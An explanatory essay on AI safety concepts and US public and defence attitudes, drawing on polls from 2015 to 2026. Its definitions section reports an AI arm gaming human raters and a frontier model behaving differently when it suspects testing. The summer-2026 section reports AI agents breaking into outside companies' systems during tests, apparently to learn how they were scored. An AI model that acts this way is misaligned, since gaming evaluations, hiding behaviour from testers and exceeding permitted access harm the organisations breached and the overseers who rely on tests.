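# How the public, experts and the defence establishment came to see AI safety as a concern

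## What AI safety means to the public, to researchers and to the military

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious unintended harm, including harm from systems that escape human control. Around 2015 few people, and even fewer in defence ministries, took the idea of such an escape seriously. By 2026 most Americans told pollsters that they worried about AI, and US law required the Pentagon to set up a senior committee on policy for advanced AI systems. Much of the argument in the intervening years was between people who meant different things by "safety".

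To the general public, AI safety means a loose set of concerns, including lost jobs, fraud and machines that run out of control. The American backlash of 2026 was as much about electricity prices and employment as about anything safety researchers study, according to the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). AI researchers mostly mean misuse, misalignment and loss of control. Armed forces had a notion of safety long before they had AI. To them, a safe system works as its specification requires and does not kill their own side. Patriot missile batteries failed on the second count in 2003, when they shot down allied aircraft.

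### A targeting aid that goes wrong

An artillery headquarters might use an AI program to scan drone video and mark every vehicle it identifies as an enemy rocket launcher. The program passes the marks to an officer, who decides whether to fire. One day, it might start marking civilian water tankers.

The program may simply be unreliable. Its training data included few snowy pictures, so it identifies vehicles poorly when snow covers them. Or an enemy may have attacked it, for instance by slipping doctored pictures into its training data (data poisoning) or by painting a pattern on the tankers that the software misreads. Or it may have learned the wrong objective. If the launchers stood under camouflage netting in every training picture, the program could have learned to find netting instead of launchers. It would then flag the tankers that farmers in this district park under nets for shade.

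Researchers call the netting failure misalignment, meaning that the system pursues an objective other than the one its developers or operators intend. A system that pursues the intended objective is aligned.

The example builds on a shorter one in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank. It shows how improving such a system can help or harm. In an invented case, the district holds 40 launchers, all in the open, and 40 tankers, all under nets. The unreliable program finds 24 launchers and wrongly marks 10 tankers. After engineers improve its vision, it finds 38 launchers and wrongly marks 2 tankers. The program that looks for netting recognises a net 60 per cent of the time, so it marks 24 tankers and no launchers. After the same upgrade, it recognises nets 95 per cent of the time and marks 38 tankers. The upgrade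 corrected most of the first program's errors but made the second program more dangerous. Better vision alone would not correct the second program's objective, though an upgrade that included pictures of uncovered launchers might.

A system can pick up a wrong objective in more than one way, and CNAS illustrates two of them with experiments. In one, researchers trained a software agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand edge. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and the netting problem is another example. In the other experiment, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This is specification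 gaming, or reward hacking. A targeting aid that was rewarded whenever the officer confirmed a mark might similarly learn to pick whatever looks most convincing to a tired officer.

For a program this simple, the netting problem seems to be just bad training data, which a more varied set of test pictures would expose, so the line between unreliability and misalignment is rather thin. The distinction is clearer for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because such models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. CNAS reports that on some tests for misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 of September 2025 indicated over 80 per cent of the time that it might be in an evaluation, against under 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic dampened the parts of the model associated with that awareness, it misbehaved more. Even a highly varied set of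 test pictures doesn't help much if the system behaves differently during testing. A misaligned system that acts over many steps can also compound its errors, whereas an unreliable one might make a mistake and recover.

### Security, misuse and loss of control

AI security is protection against people who attack, steal or misuse AI systems. It covers the doctored training pictures as well as misuse, which is harm that people do with AI on purpose. A militia that steals the targeting aid and uses it to hunt ambulances is misusing it, even though the program may be working perfectly. Safety and security overlap in practice, since a model that an enemy has tampered with can look much like a misaligned one, and many of the same tools detect both. But misalignment can arise from ordinary training, with no enemy involved. The choice between the two words has also become political, as when Britain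 renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

Loss of control is harder to define. Broadly, it means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The netting program does not meet this definition, because the officer can switch it off. It would come closer if it could copy itself to other machines and keep running after the headquarters had shut down the original.

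Others define loss of control much more broadly. One policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and on a literal reading it covers even a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, handles this range by grading warnings from 0 to 5. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that writers on the subject rarely define "control" itself, and that people can lose it without any machine gaining it if AI causes enough disruption. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrow definition for emergency planning because catastrophes call for a different response from guardrail failures.

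Evidence of loss of control is everywhere if guardrail failures count, but there may be none if the term is used in its narrow sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats misalignment as making loss of control more likely, and records wide disagreement among experts about how likely it is. The most extreme concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Even an irreversible loss of control would not necessarily lead to either outcome.

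### Safety as engineers use the word

Safety engineers in the armed forces and in industries such as nuclear power would recognise little of this vocabulary. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) sets out the older meaning of safety, which is preventing a system from having hazardous effects on its surroundings, whether on people, the environment or military equipment. The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, requires engineers to eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the risk from the rest.

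For this kind of safety, engineers grade a protective function by its "safety integrity level", which sets how often it may fail when needed. At level 1 it may fail between 1 and 10 per cent of the time, and at level 4 between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent. The developer then writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Armed forces decide whether they can rely on a system through assurance, the wider process of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that the targeting aid meets its specification, while validation checks that it does its job at the front, among real tankers and nets.

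Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of taking over these terms and emptying them of their meaning. They argue that alignment is about whether a system does what someone intends, while safety is about the harm it does, including harm from the intention itself. The targeting aid shows that they have a point. A perfectly aligned version would find every launcher, including the one beside a hospital, but it would still be unsafe if nobody had worked out what happens when the officer fires at that one.

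They also object that AI laboratories now both measure risks and decide whether to accept them. Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer who pioneered formal risk analysis, held that technologists should leave that decision to society. They add that the laboratories use the fear of a race with China to justify looser limits for military AI.

That last charge does not fit everyone who uses the newer vocabulary. CNAS draws on alignment research to argue for more demanding government tests. It also identifies a weakness in the older approach. Conventional software follows explicit rules that an engineer can trace, but a neural network learns from data, and its behaviour comes from as many as trillions of numerical parameters that nobody can read like code. The engineers are right that calling such a system "safe" means little without a stated use and a tolerable failure rate. But a failure rate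 measured on the test range is useful only if the system behaves the same way in the field, and alignment researchers doubt that it will.

### The American institutions

The Department of Defense runs the US armed forces from the Pentagon. Since a September 2025 executive order, it has also used the name Department of War, which the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes as a secondary designation.

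The US Department of Defense's central body for AI is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The department created it in late 2021 from several smaller units, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Maven programme, as MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* recounts. Its head reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the department placed the office under its research and engineering arm. The same office defines the department's AI terms and has the stated mission of speeding up the adoption of data, analytics and AI.

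In November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. The new name could mislead, because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work. President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the phrase covers everything that already counted as AI in law, so it includes the targeting aid that cannot tell a launcher from a net.

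Congress directs this work mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The House and Senate armed services committees, which also oversee the department, draft the act. The two chambers then pass their versions and settle the differences. The act authorises programmes and spending, but separate appropriations laws provide the money. It can also order the department to write a policy, create a committee or report back. In the act for fiscal year 2026, section 1533 requires the department to develop standard ways of assessing AI models, and section 1535 creates the senior committee on advanced AI. Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing AI before they buy it.

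### The Pentagon's definition of alignment

CDAO's lexicon of AI terms defines "alignment" only for generative AI, as "a measure of whether artificial intelligence models represent human preferences or values" in their behaviour and outputs. The office took the definition from a June 2022 keyword list for BIG-bench, a set of language-model tests that Google researchers created. It files the entry under ethics and governance, although the lexicon has separate categories for security and performance.

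CNAS uses the narrower sense common among safety researchers, in which an aligned system pursues the intended objectives. Some academics, like the Pentagon, use the word more broadly, to include ethics and social effects. The two definitions can classify the same system differently. To a researcher, the netting program is plainly misaligned, but the lexicon's definition may not cover it, because the program only marks vehicles in video and doesn't generate anything. A generative model that drafts strike plans exactly as its commanders wish is aligned in the researchers' sense, but whether it represents "human preferences or values" depends on whose are counted, since it presumably doesn't represent the enemy's.

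Commercial training makes the mismatch worse. Developers have often tried to make models helpful, honest and harmless, while military work requires keeping secrets, deceiving an enemy and using force under orders. An officer who learned the word "alignment" from the lexicon could reasonably take it as a request to give a weapon the moral reservations of a civilian.

The lexicon has no separate entries for "safety", "misalignment", "loss of control" or "assurance", but other entries cover some of the same concerns. "Governable", one of the principles in the department's Responsible AI programme for lawful and reliable systems, calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. This is close to what researchers worried about loss of control want. The entry for "dual-use foundation model", which comes from a 2023 presidential order, lists evasion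 of human control through deception among the dangers. The gaps may only reflect the lexicon's age, since several entries describe the field as of December 2023. Still, the lexicon describes one prompting technique as a way of "overcoming the alignment problem" by getting output closer to the desired format, which suggests that "alignment" could then mean little more than producing well-formatted answers.

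### Awareness, concern, salience and support for action

Polls and policy papers often fail to distinguish between four things. Awareness is whether people have heard of a risk. Concern is how worried they say they are when asked. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with others, which pollsters can gauge by asking people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. Support for action is whether they favour a remedy, such as a law or a ban. A nurse who has read about runaway AI may tell a pollster that she is very worried and would back strict rules, but rarely think about AI otherwise and choose a candidate based on hospital funding.

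A Quinnipiac University poll cited by the Hindustan Times found that 71 per cent of respondents favoured stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. These figures measure support for action, but they do not show how many respondents have heard of misalignment or would change their vote over it. A good share of the opposition to data centres may be due to concern about electricity bills.

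Official documents need the same care. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is better evidence of awareness than of concern, since the strategy treats delay as the greater risk. Counting mentions of alignment in defence papers would miss that distinction, and CNAS points out that the strategy never defines the word. Section 1535 of the NDAA certainly shows support for action, but members of Congress vote on the whole act, including its pay rises and ships, so the vote cannot show how many of them worry about misaligned AI.

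## What opinion polls show since 2015

Most surveys about AI give only a snapshot of public opinion, and series that repeat the same question for long enough to show a change are rare, according to Our World in Data, which compiles long-run statistics. The few American series measure two attitudes that are easy to confuse: general unease about AI and its effects, and worry that AI could destroy humanity. Both had risen by 2023, but the trend since then depends a good deal on which question people were asked.

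### General unease about AI

The most useful American series on general unease comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. Since 2021 it has asked members of its national panel six times how the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. The possible answers are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The totals and dates in the table come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), and the figures by age group come from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). All figures are percentages.

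| Field dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

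Fourteen points of the 15-point rise since 2021 came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT appeared. Most of the newly concerned had probably been equally concerned and excited before, since the "equally both" answer fell ten points over those months and "more excited" fell five. The concerned share has barely moved since. The 2026 poll had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small changes after 2023 could easily be sampling error. The one-point difference between 2021 and 2022 is even weaker evidence of a change in opinion, because Pew worded the question differently in 2021, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explaining what they do.

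The overall share of concerned adults held steady, but two age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026 the concerned share rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Pew Research Center highlights the under-30s, who in 2021 were the least concerned and most excited group. A quarter of them leaned towards excitement that year, against 11 per cent in 2026. Pew doesn't comment on the fall among those aged 50 to 64, which is nearly as large. Figures for a single age group are noisier than the total, but a decline across three successive surveys is unlikely to be due to chance. The other two groups changed little, from 48 to 51 per cent among people aged 30 to 49 and from 61 to 59 per cent among those aged 65 and over.

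In a series that Gallup runs with Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026, according to *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The rise after 2025 only returned the share to about its 2023 level. Adults under 30 are again the exception, with an increase from 30 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026. Since the total did not rise over the same period, older adults must on balance have become less negative, which fits Pew's results.

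Other pollsters did find that opinion worsened after 2024. In April 2025, 44 per cent of adults told Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, rising to 55 per cent by March 2026. Most of the increase seems to have come from people with no opinion, whose share dropped from 18 to 11 per cent. The share expecting more harm than good was 53 per cent in September, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The polling company YouGov (2025) found that the share expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. It was 46 per cent when YouGov (2026) asked again in early April 2026.

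These results are compatible with the flat trend in Pew's polling. Pew's question here is about the balance between two feelings, which may have settled in 2023. The other questions are about AI's consequences, and Americans have become more pessimistic about those, most clearly about work. In Pew's polling, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026. Quinnipiac's comparable figure rose from 56 to 70 per cent in eleven months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans also think AI is developing too fast.

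How uneasy the public appears depends heavily on the answers that pollsters offer. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11 per cent a positive one, while the remaining half were unsure or gave no answer. A few weeks later, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57 per cent considered AI bad for society and 42 per cent good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The 18-point rise in negative answers probably came from nearly everyone in the second poll picking a side, when only half had done so in the first, rather than from people changing their minds. Gallup's 39 per cent is lower than Quinnipiac's 53 per cent for a similar reason,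 since Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent do.

### Worry about human survival up to 2025

In an unusually early poll on this worry, Monmouth University in New Jersey asked Americans in 2015 how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Forty-four per cent were very or somewhat worried, rising to 55 per cent when it asked again in early 2023. The rise could have happened at any time between the two polls, but the second poll came before the open letters and public warnings of spring 2023, so those cannot explain it.

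Between the two Monmouth polls, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov in June 2018. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform the typical person at almost every economically relevant task. In the long run, 34 per cent expected it to harm humanity and 26 per cent expected it to do good. Twelve per cent chose the worst answer, "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". That is far below the figures in both Monmouth polls, mainly because Zhang and Dafoe asked people what they expected to happen, while Monmouth asked whether a possibility worried them.

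YouGov has repeated a question about extinction more often than anyone else. On 3 April 2023 it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, for a total of 46 per cent.

The first poll may have overstated concern, because respondents had just answered a question about pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and the wording of the extinction question seemed to imply that AI could cause it. YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It moved the pause question to the end, asked first about human extinction from any cause, and included questions about eight possible causes besides AI. Respondents could also answer that extinction by AI was impossible, which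 10 per cent did. Concern about extinction by AI was almost identical to that in the first poll, with 18 per cent very concerned and 28 per cent somewhat concerned.

So the order of the questions made little difference to the figure, but the second poll gives other reasons not to read too much into it. AI came fifth of the nine causes. Two-thirds of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and the same share about world war. Just over half were concerned about a pandemic, and just over half about climate change. A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion. Only 43 per cent had said they were concerned about human extinction in general, slightly fewer than then said they were concerned about extinction by AI, although anyone who fears the second should also fear the first. YouGov's explanation is that naming a specific cause makes people more likely to express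 concern.

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Someone who thinks AI has a one per cent chance of causing extinction could reasonably be very concerned, because the outcome would be so bad. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely, but centuries away, might not be concerned at all. Some people who say they are concerned are no doubt reporting how bad the outcome would be rather than how likely they think it is.

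Later readings on the same question fell and then partly recovered. YouGov (2023) recorded 43 per cent among 1,989 adults in November 2023. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports 36 per cent in a survey of 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024. The figure was 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in a poll of 1,112 adult citizens on 27–30 June. That last poll had a margin of error of about four points, so the recovery may be smaller or larger than it looks. None of the later readings exceeds those of April 2023.

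Worry about extinction also follows a different age pattern from general unease about AI. In April 2023, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. When Pew asked about AI in daily life that summer, the oldest group leaned most towards concern and the youngest least. Young people worry more about human extinction from any cause, which partly explains their greater concern about extinction from AI.

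Familiarity with AI does not seem to reduce concern either. In the second April 2023 poll, 63 per cent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, against 37 per cent of those who never did. At the end of 2024, concern was 49 per cent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36 per cent overall. Age may explain some of this, if young people use these tools more. But in June 2025, 51 per cent of weekly users told YouGov that AI would be good for society, about twice the share of all Americans.

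### The polls of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, after a summer of security incidents and public warnings from AI companies, several American pollsters asked about human survival within a few weeks of each other. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico. The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

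| Poll | When and whom | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults, online | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate: 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September, adults | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned: 38% very, 35% somewhat |
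| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to 5 October, registered voters | Whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% yes |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October, adults | How high the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI is | 33% "high risk" |

These polls could support a headline that a third of Americans fear extinction by AI, or one that nearly three-quarters do. The gap has more to do with the wording of the questions than with differences in opinion. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent includes anyone who is at least somewhat concerned that something "could potentially" happen. The Reuters/Ipsos question also concerns a possibility, and a cautious person might agree that AI *could* get out of control while expecting that it won't. The 33 per cent in the ABC poll includes only people who called the risk high.

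The strongest answers are much closer together. In Quinnipiac's poll 38 per cent were very concerned, in Politico's 37 per cent called the risk almost certain or significant, and in the ABC poll 33 per cent called it high. The answers are not equivalent, so some of the agreement may be chance. Still, somewhat over a third of Americans seem to have regarded AI as a serious threat to human survival that autumn, and roughly another quarter to a third would probably express a milder worry if a pollster raised it.

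The public fears what safety researchers call misuse more than loss of control, so even people who are worried about survival may be thinking of something other than a machine that escapes human control. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use the models for harm. Extinction came last among the five risks that The Pulse of NH lists from the ABC poll, in which 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

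An earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll, in August 2025, included a question relevant to programs like the artillery targeting aid. Of 4,446 US adults, 48 per cent said that AI should never pick military targets, 24 per cent were open to it and 28 per cent were unsure, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*. People might object less to a program that suggests targets to an officer than to one that selects them, but these figures don't show whether they do.

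Support for slowing AI down depends on the options a poll offers. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, they preferred a pause by 48 to 31 per cent. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them only to slow down. Some people who backed Politico's pause would presumably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered it.

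Adding arguments to the question made little difference in YouGov's second poll of April 2023, which split respondents at random into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57 per cent when the question contained no arguments, 61 per cent when it included the fears of technology leaders, and 60 per cent when it also included the critics' case. With about 330 people in each group, differences of this size could be due to chance.

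### Has worry about survival surged?

Concern hardly changed in the one poll series that spans the summer of 2026. In October 2026, 62 per cent of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, "roughly the same share" as in August 2025, according to CNA. In May 2023, 61 per cent of 4,415 adults had told the same pollster that AI posed risks to humanity. That earlier figure gives no sign of a surge either, but it is only a rough guide because the wording was different and the sample was not limited to voters. Press accounts of the autumn polls nonetheless often took them as evidence of rising fear. The Express Tribune, for example, presented Politico's result as a sign of growing public concern, although a single poll cannot show growth.

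YouGov's poll of June 2025 (43 per cent) and Quinnipiac's of September 2026 (73 per cent) asked different questions, so the 30-point gap between them is not evidence of a rise. YouGov asked about AI causing "the end of the human race", while Quinnipiac asked about AI that could potentially threaten survival, which is a much weaker claim.

The flat series counts how many people accept that AI could get out of control, so it cannot show whether they became more worried. About six in ten may already have accepted this by 2023, and if many of them went from vague suspicion to real alarm in 2026, the percentage would not change. Other polls give some reason to suspect this happened. The "very concerned" share was between 16 and 19 per cent in YouGov's polls from April 2023 to June 2025, against 38 per cent in Quinnipiac's in 2026. The difference in wording might account for much of that gap, though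 perhaps not all of it. Concern may therefore have intensified, but a large rise in the number of worried people is hard to reconcile with the Reuters/Ipsos result.

The political make-up of people worried about AI may have changed more than their number. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70 per cent of Donald Trump's voters agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60 per cent of Joe Biden's. In Politico's poll of September 2026, the figures were 70 per cent for Kamala Harris's voters and 60 per cent for Trump's. The pollsters asked different questions and grouped people by their votes in different elections. In the ABC poll, Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, by 40 per cent to 24 per cent. Still, majorities of both Harris's and Trump's voters in Politico's poll saw at least a moderate risk.

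### Britain and other countries

British polling supports the view that the main change came around 2023. YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three causes most likely to bring about human extinction. The share choosing "robots/artificial intelligence" was 5 per cent in 2016, 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent in 2023 (YouGov, 2023). No other cause's share rose over the 15 months to the 2023 poll. AI was still far behind nuclear war, which 55 per cent chose, and climate change, which 38 per cent chose.

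This method gives a much lower figure than asking people directly how concerned they are, because respondents can pick only three dangers. It is also probably closer to what people think about unprompted. When YouGov separately asked Britons what came to mind first about AI, 17 per cent had apocalyptic thoughts and 52 per cent thought of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society. Far more people supported precautions than were afraid. Sixty-four per cent wanted the government to draw up realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up from 44 per cent a year before and 27 per cent in 2016.

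British worries also centre on work in more recent polling. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in the UK are worried about AI's economic impact and six in ten expect it to eliminate more jobs than it creates. One in five thinks it will cause civil unrest.

Americans were among the people most concerned about AI in a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent were more excited. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50 per cent, and lowest in South Korea, at 16 per cent. Wealth alone does not explain the pattern, since about half of Brazilians were also mainly concerned. Nor does closeness to the technology, since South Korea is a major producer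 of the memory chips that AI systems need.

The research company Ipsos runs a yearly AI Monitor in about 30 countries and asks about the two feelings separately, so people can report both. In 2025 about half of respondents said that products using AI excited them, and about half said that such products made them nervous. Nervousness was more common than excitement in the English-speaking countries, while the reverse was true in much of South-East Asia. Neither survey measures worry about human survival, and a Korean who is excited about AI at work may still fear losing control of it, much as young Americans did in 2023.

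## What changed public opinion, and how much it counts in politics

Concern about AI rose mostly in 2023, and the best-known public warnings seem to explain little of the rise. The table lists the main warnings and events beside the nearest polls. In every row after the first, the before and after figures come from the same poll question.

| When | What happened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
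| July 2014 to January 2015 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, warnings from Hawking and Musk, first open letter | No poll | Monmouth, 2015: 44% of Americans worried about human survival |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Pew, November 2021: 37% more concerned than excited | December 2022: 38%; August 2023: 52% |
| March to May 2023 | Pause letter, Hinton's resignation, extinction statement | YouGov, 3 April 2023 (after the pause letter only): 46% concerned about extinction by AI | November 2023: 43% |
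| September and October 2025 | Book by Yudkowsky and Soares, superintelligence statement | Pew, June 2025: 50% more concerned than excited | June 2026: 52% |
| July to September 2026 | AI agents break into outside companies, laboratory heads ask for a slower pace | Quinnipiac, March 2026: 55% expect more harm than good in daily life | September 2026: 53% |

### Warnings before and after ChatGPT

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more intelligent than people could pursue objectives its makers never intended and stop them from correcting it. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race. The entrepreneur Elon Musk called it humanity's biggest existential threat. Both signed a January 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a new American non-profit, calling for research on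 keeping AI beneficial. There is no earlier poll to compare with Monmouth's, so nobody can tell how much of its 44 per cent came from these warnings and how much from decades of films. In a 2026 Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed about AI still brought up *The Terminator*.

British polling suggests that the early warnings had a small effect. In 2016, only one Briton in twenty picked AI as a likely cause of human extinction. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of New York Times articles and found that worries about losing control of AI had grown in recent years, although coverage overall remained more optimistic than pessimistic.

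Pew polled about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared and found almost no change, but few people had used the program by then. The 14-point jump came over the next eight months, which also included all the warnings of 2023, so Pew's series can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings. The jump seems to be about AI, because Americans' general mood barely changed. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 71 per cent said the country was heading in the wrong direction in December 2022 and 74 per cent said so the following August.

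The first warning of 2023 came in March, when the Future of Life Institute published another letter, calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

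That July, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the sentence in a YouGov poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), though agreeing did not commit them to anything. Concern about extinction was no higher in November than it had been in April, before Hinton's resignation and the statement. The rise in Monmouth's polls came before the pause letter.

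The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT caused most of the change in public opinion, and that the warnings helped people interpret what they were seeing. Hawking and Musk were at least as famous as anyone who signed the 2023 warnings, but their earlier warnings seem to have moved few people when there was no product to try at home. This inference rests on one comparison, and there are too few polls to rule out that the pause letter had a real effect in its first days.

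The warnings of 2025 went further. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Neither had a visible effect on the polls. YouGov recorded an increase in pessimism about AI's effect on society, but this came earlier, between December 2024 and June 2025.

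General pessimism does not explain that increase, because the share of people in AP-NORC's polls who said the country was heading in the wrong direction fell from 70 to 62 per cent over the same months. Pessimism might explain part of the later rise in Quinnipiac's polls, since AP-NORC's figure was back up to 72 per cent by April 2026.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could attack computer systems. The agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three other organisations during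 misconfigured tests. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

Something close to the researchers' scenario was now on the front pages, and the companies themselves had confirmed it. Yet in the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share of voters who think AI could get out of control was about the same in October as in August 2025. Polls on the speed of AI development show a similar pattern. In January, 59 per cent of respondents told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly (Draeger, 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*). The figure was 63 per cent in February in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and 71 per cent in May in a YouGov poll (2026). AP-NORC found 64 per cent in the autumn, with 27 per cent calling the pace about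 right and 8 per cent too slow.

Fox and AP-NORC gave respondents similar answer options, so comparing their polls is probably fairest. That comparison allows for a rise of about five points at most. Pew's respondents could also say they were unsure, and 16 per cent did. The share fell when measured against YouGov's figure.

But the parties may have moved apart. Around the end of May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's autumn poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about half of Republicans. The change of pollster could explain some of the difference between the polls. But President Trump had argued against a slowdown in the intervening months, and some of his supporters may have come to agree with him.

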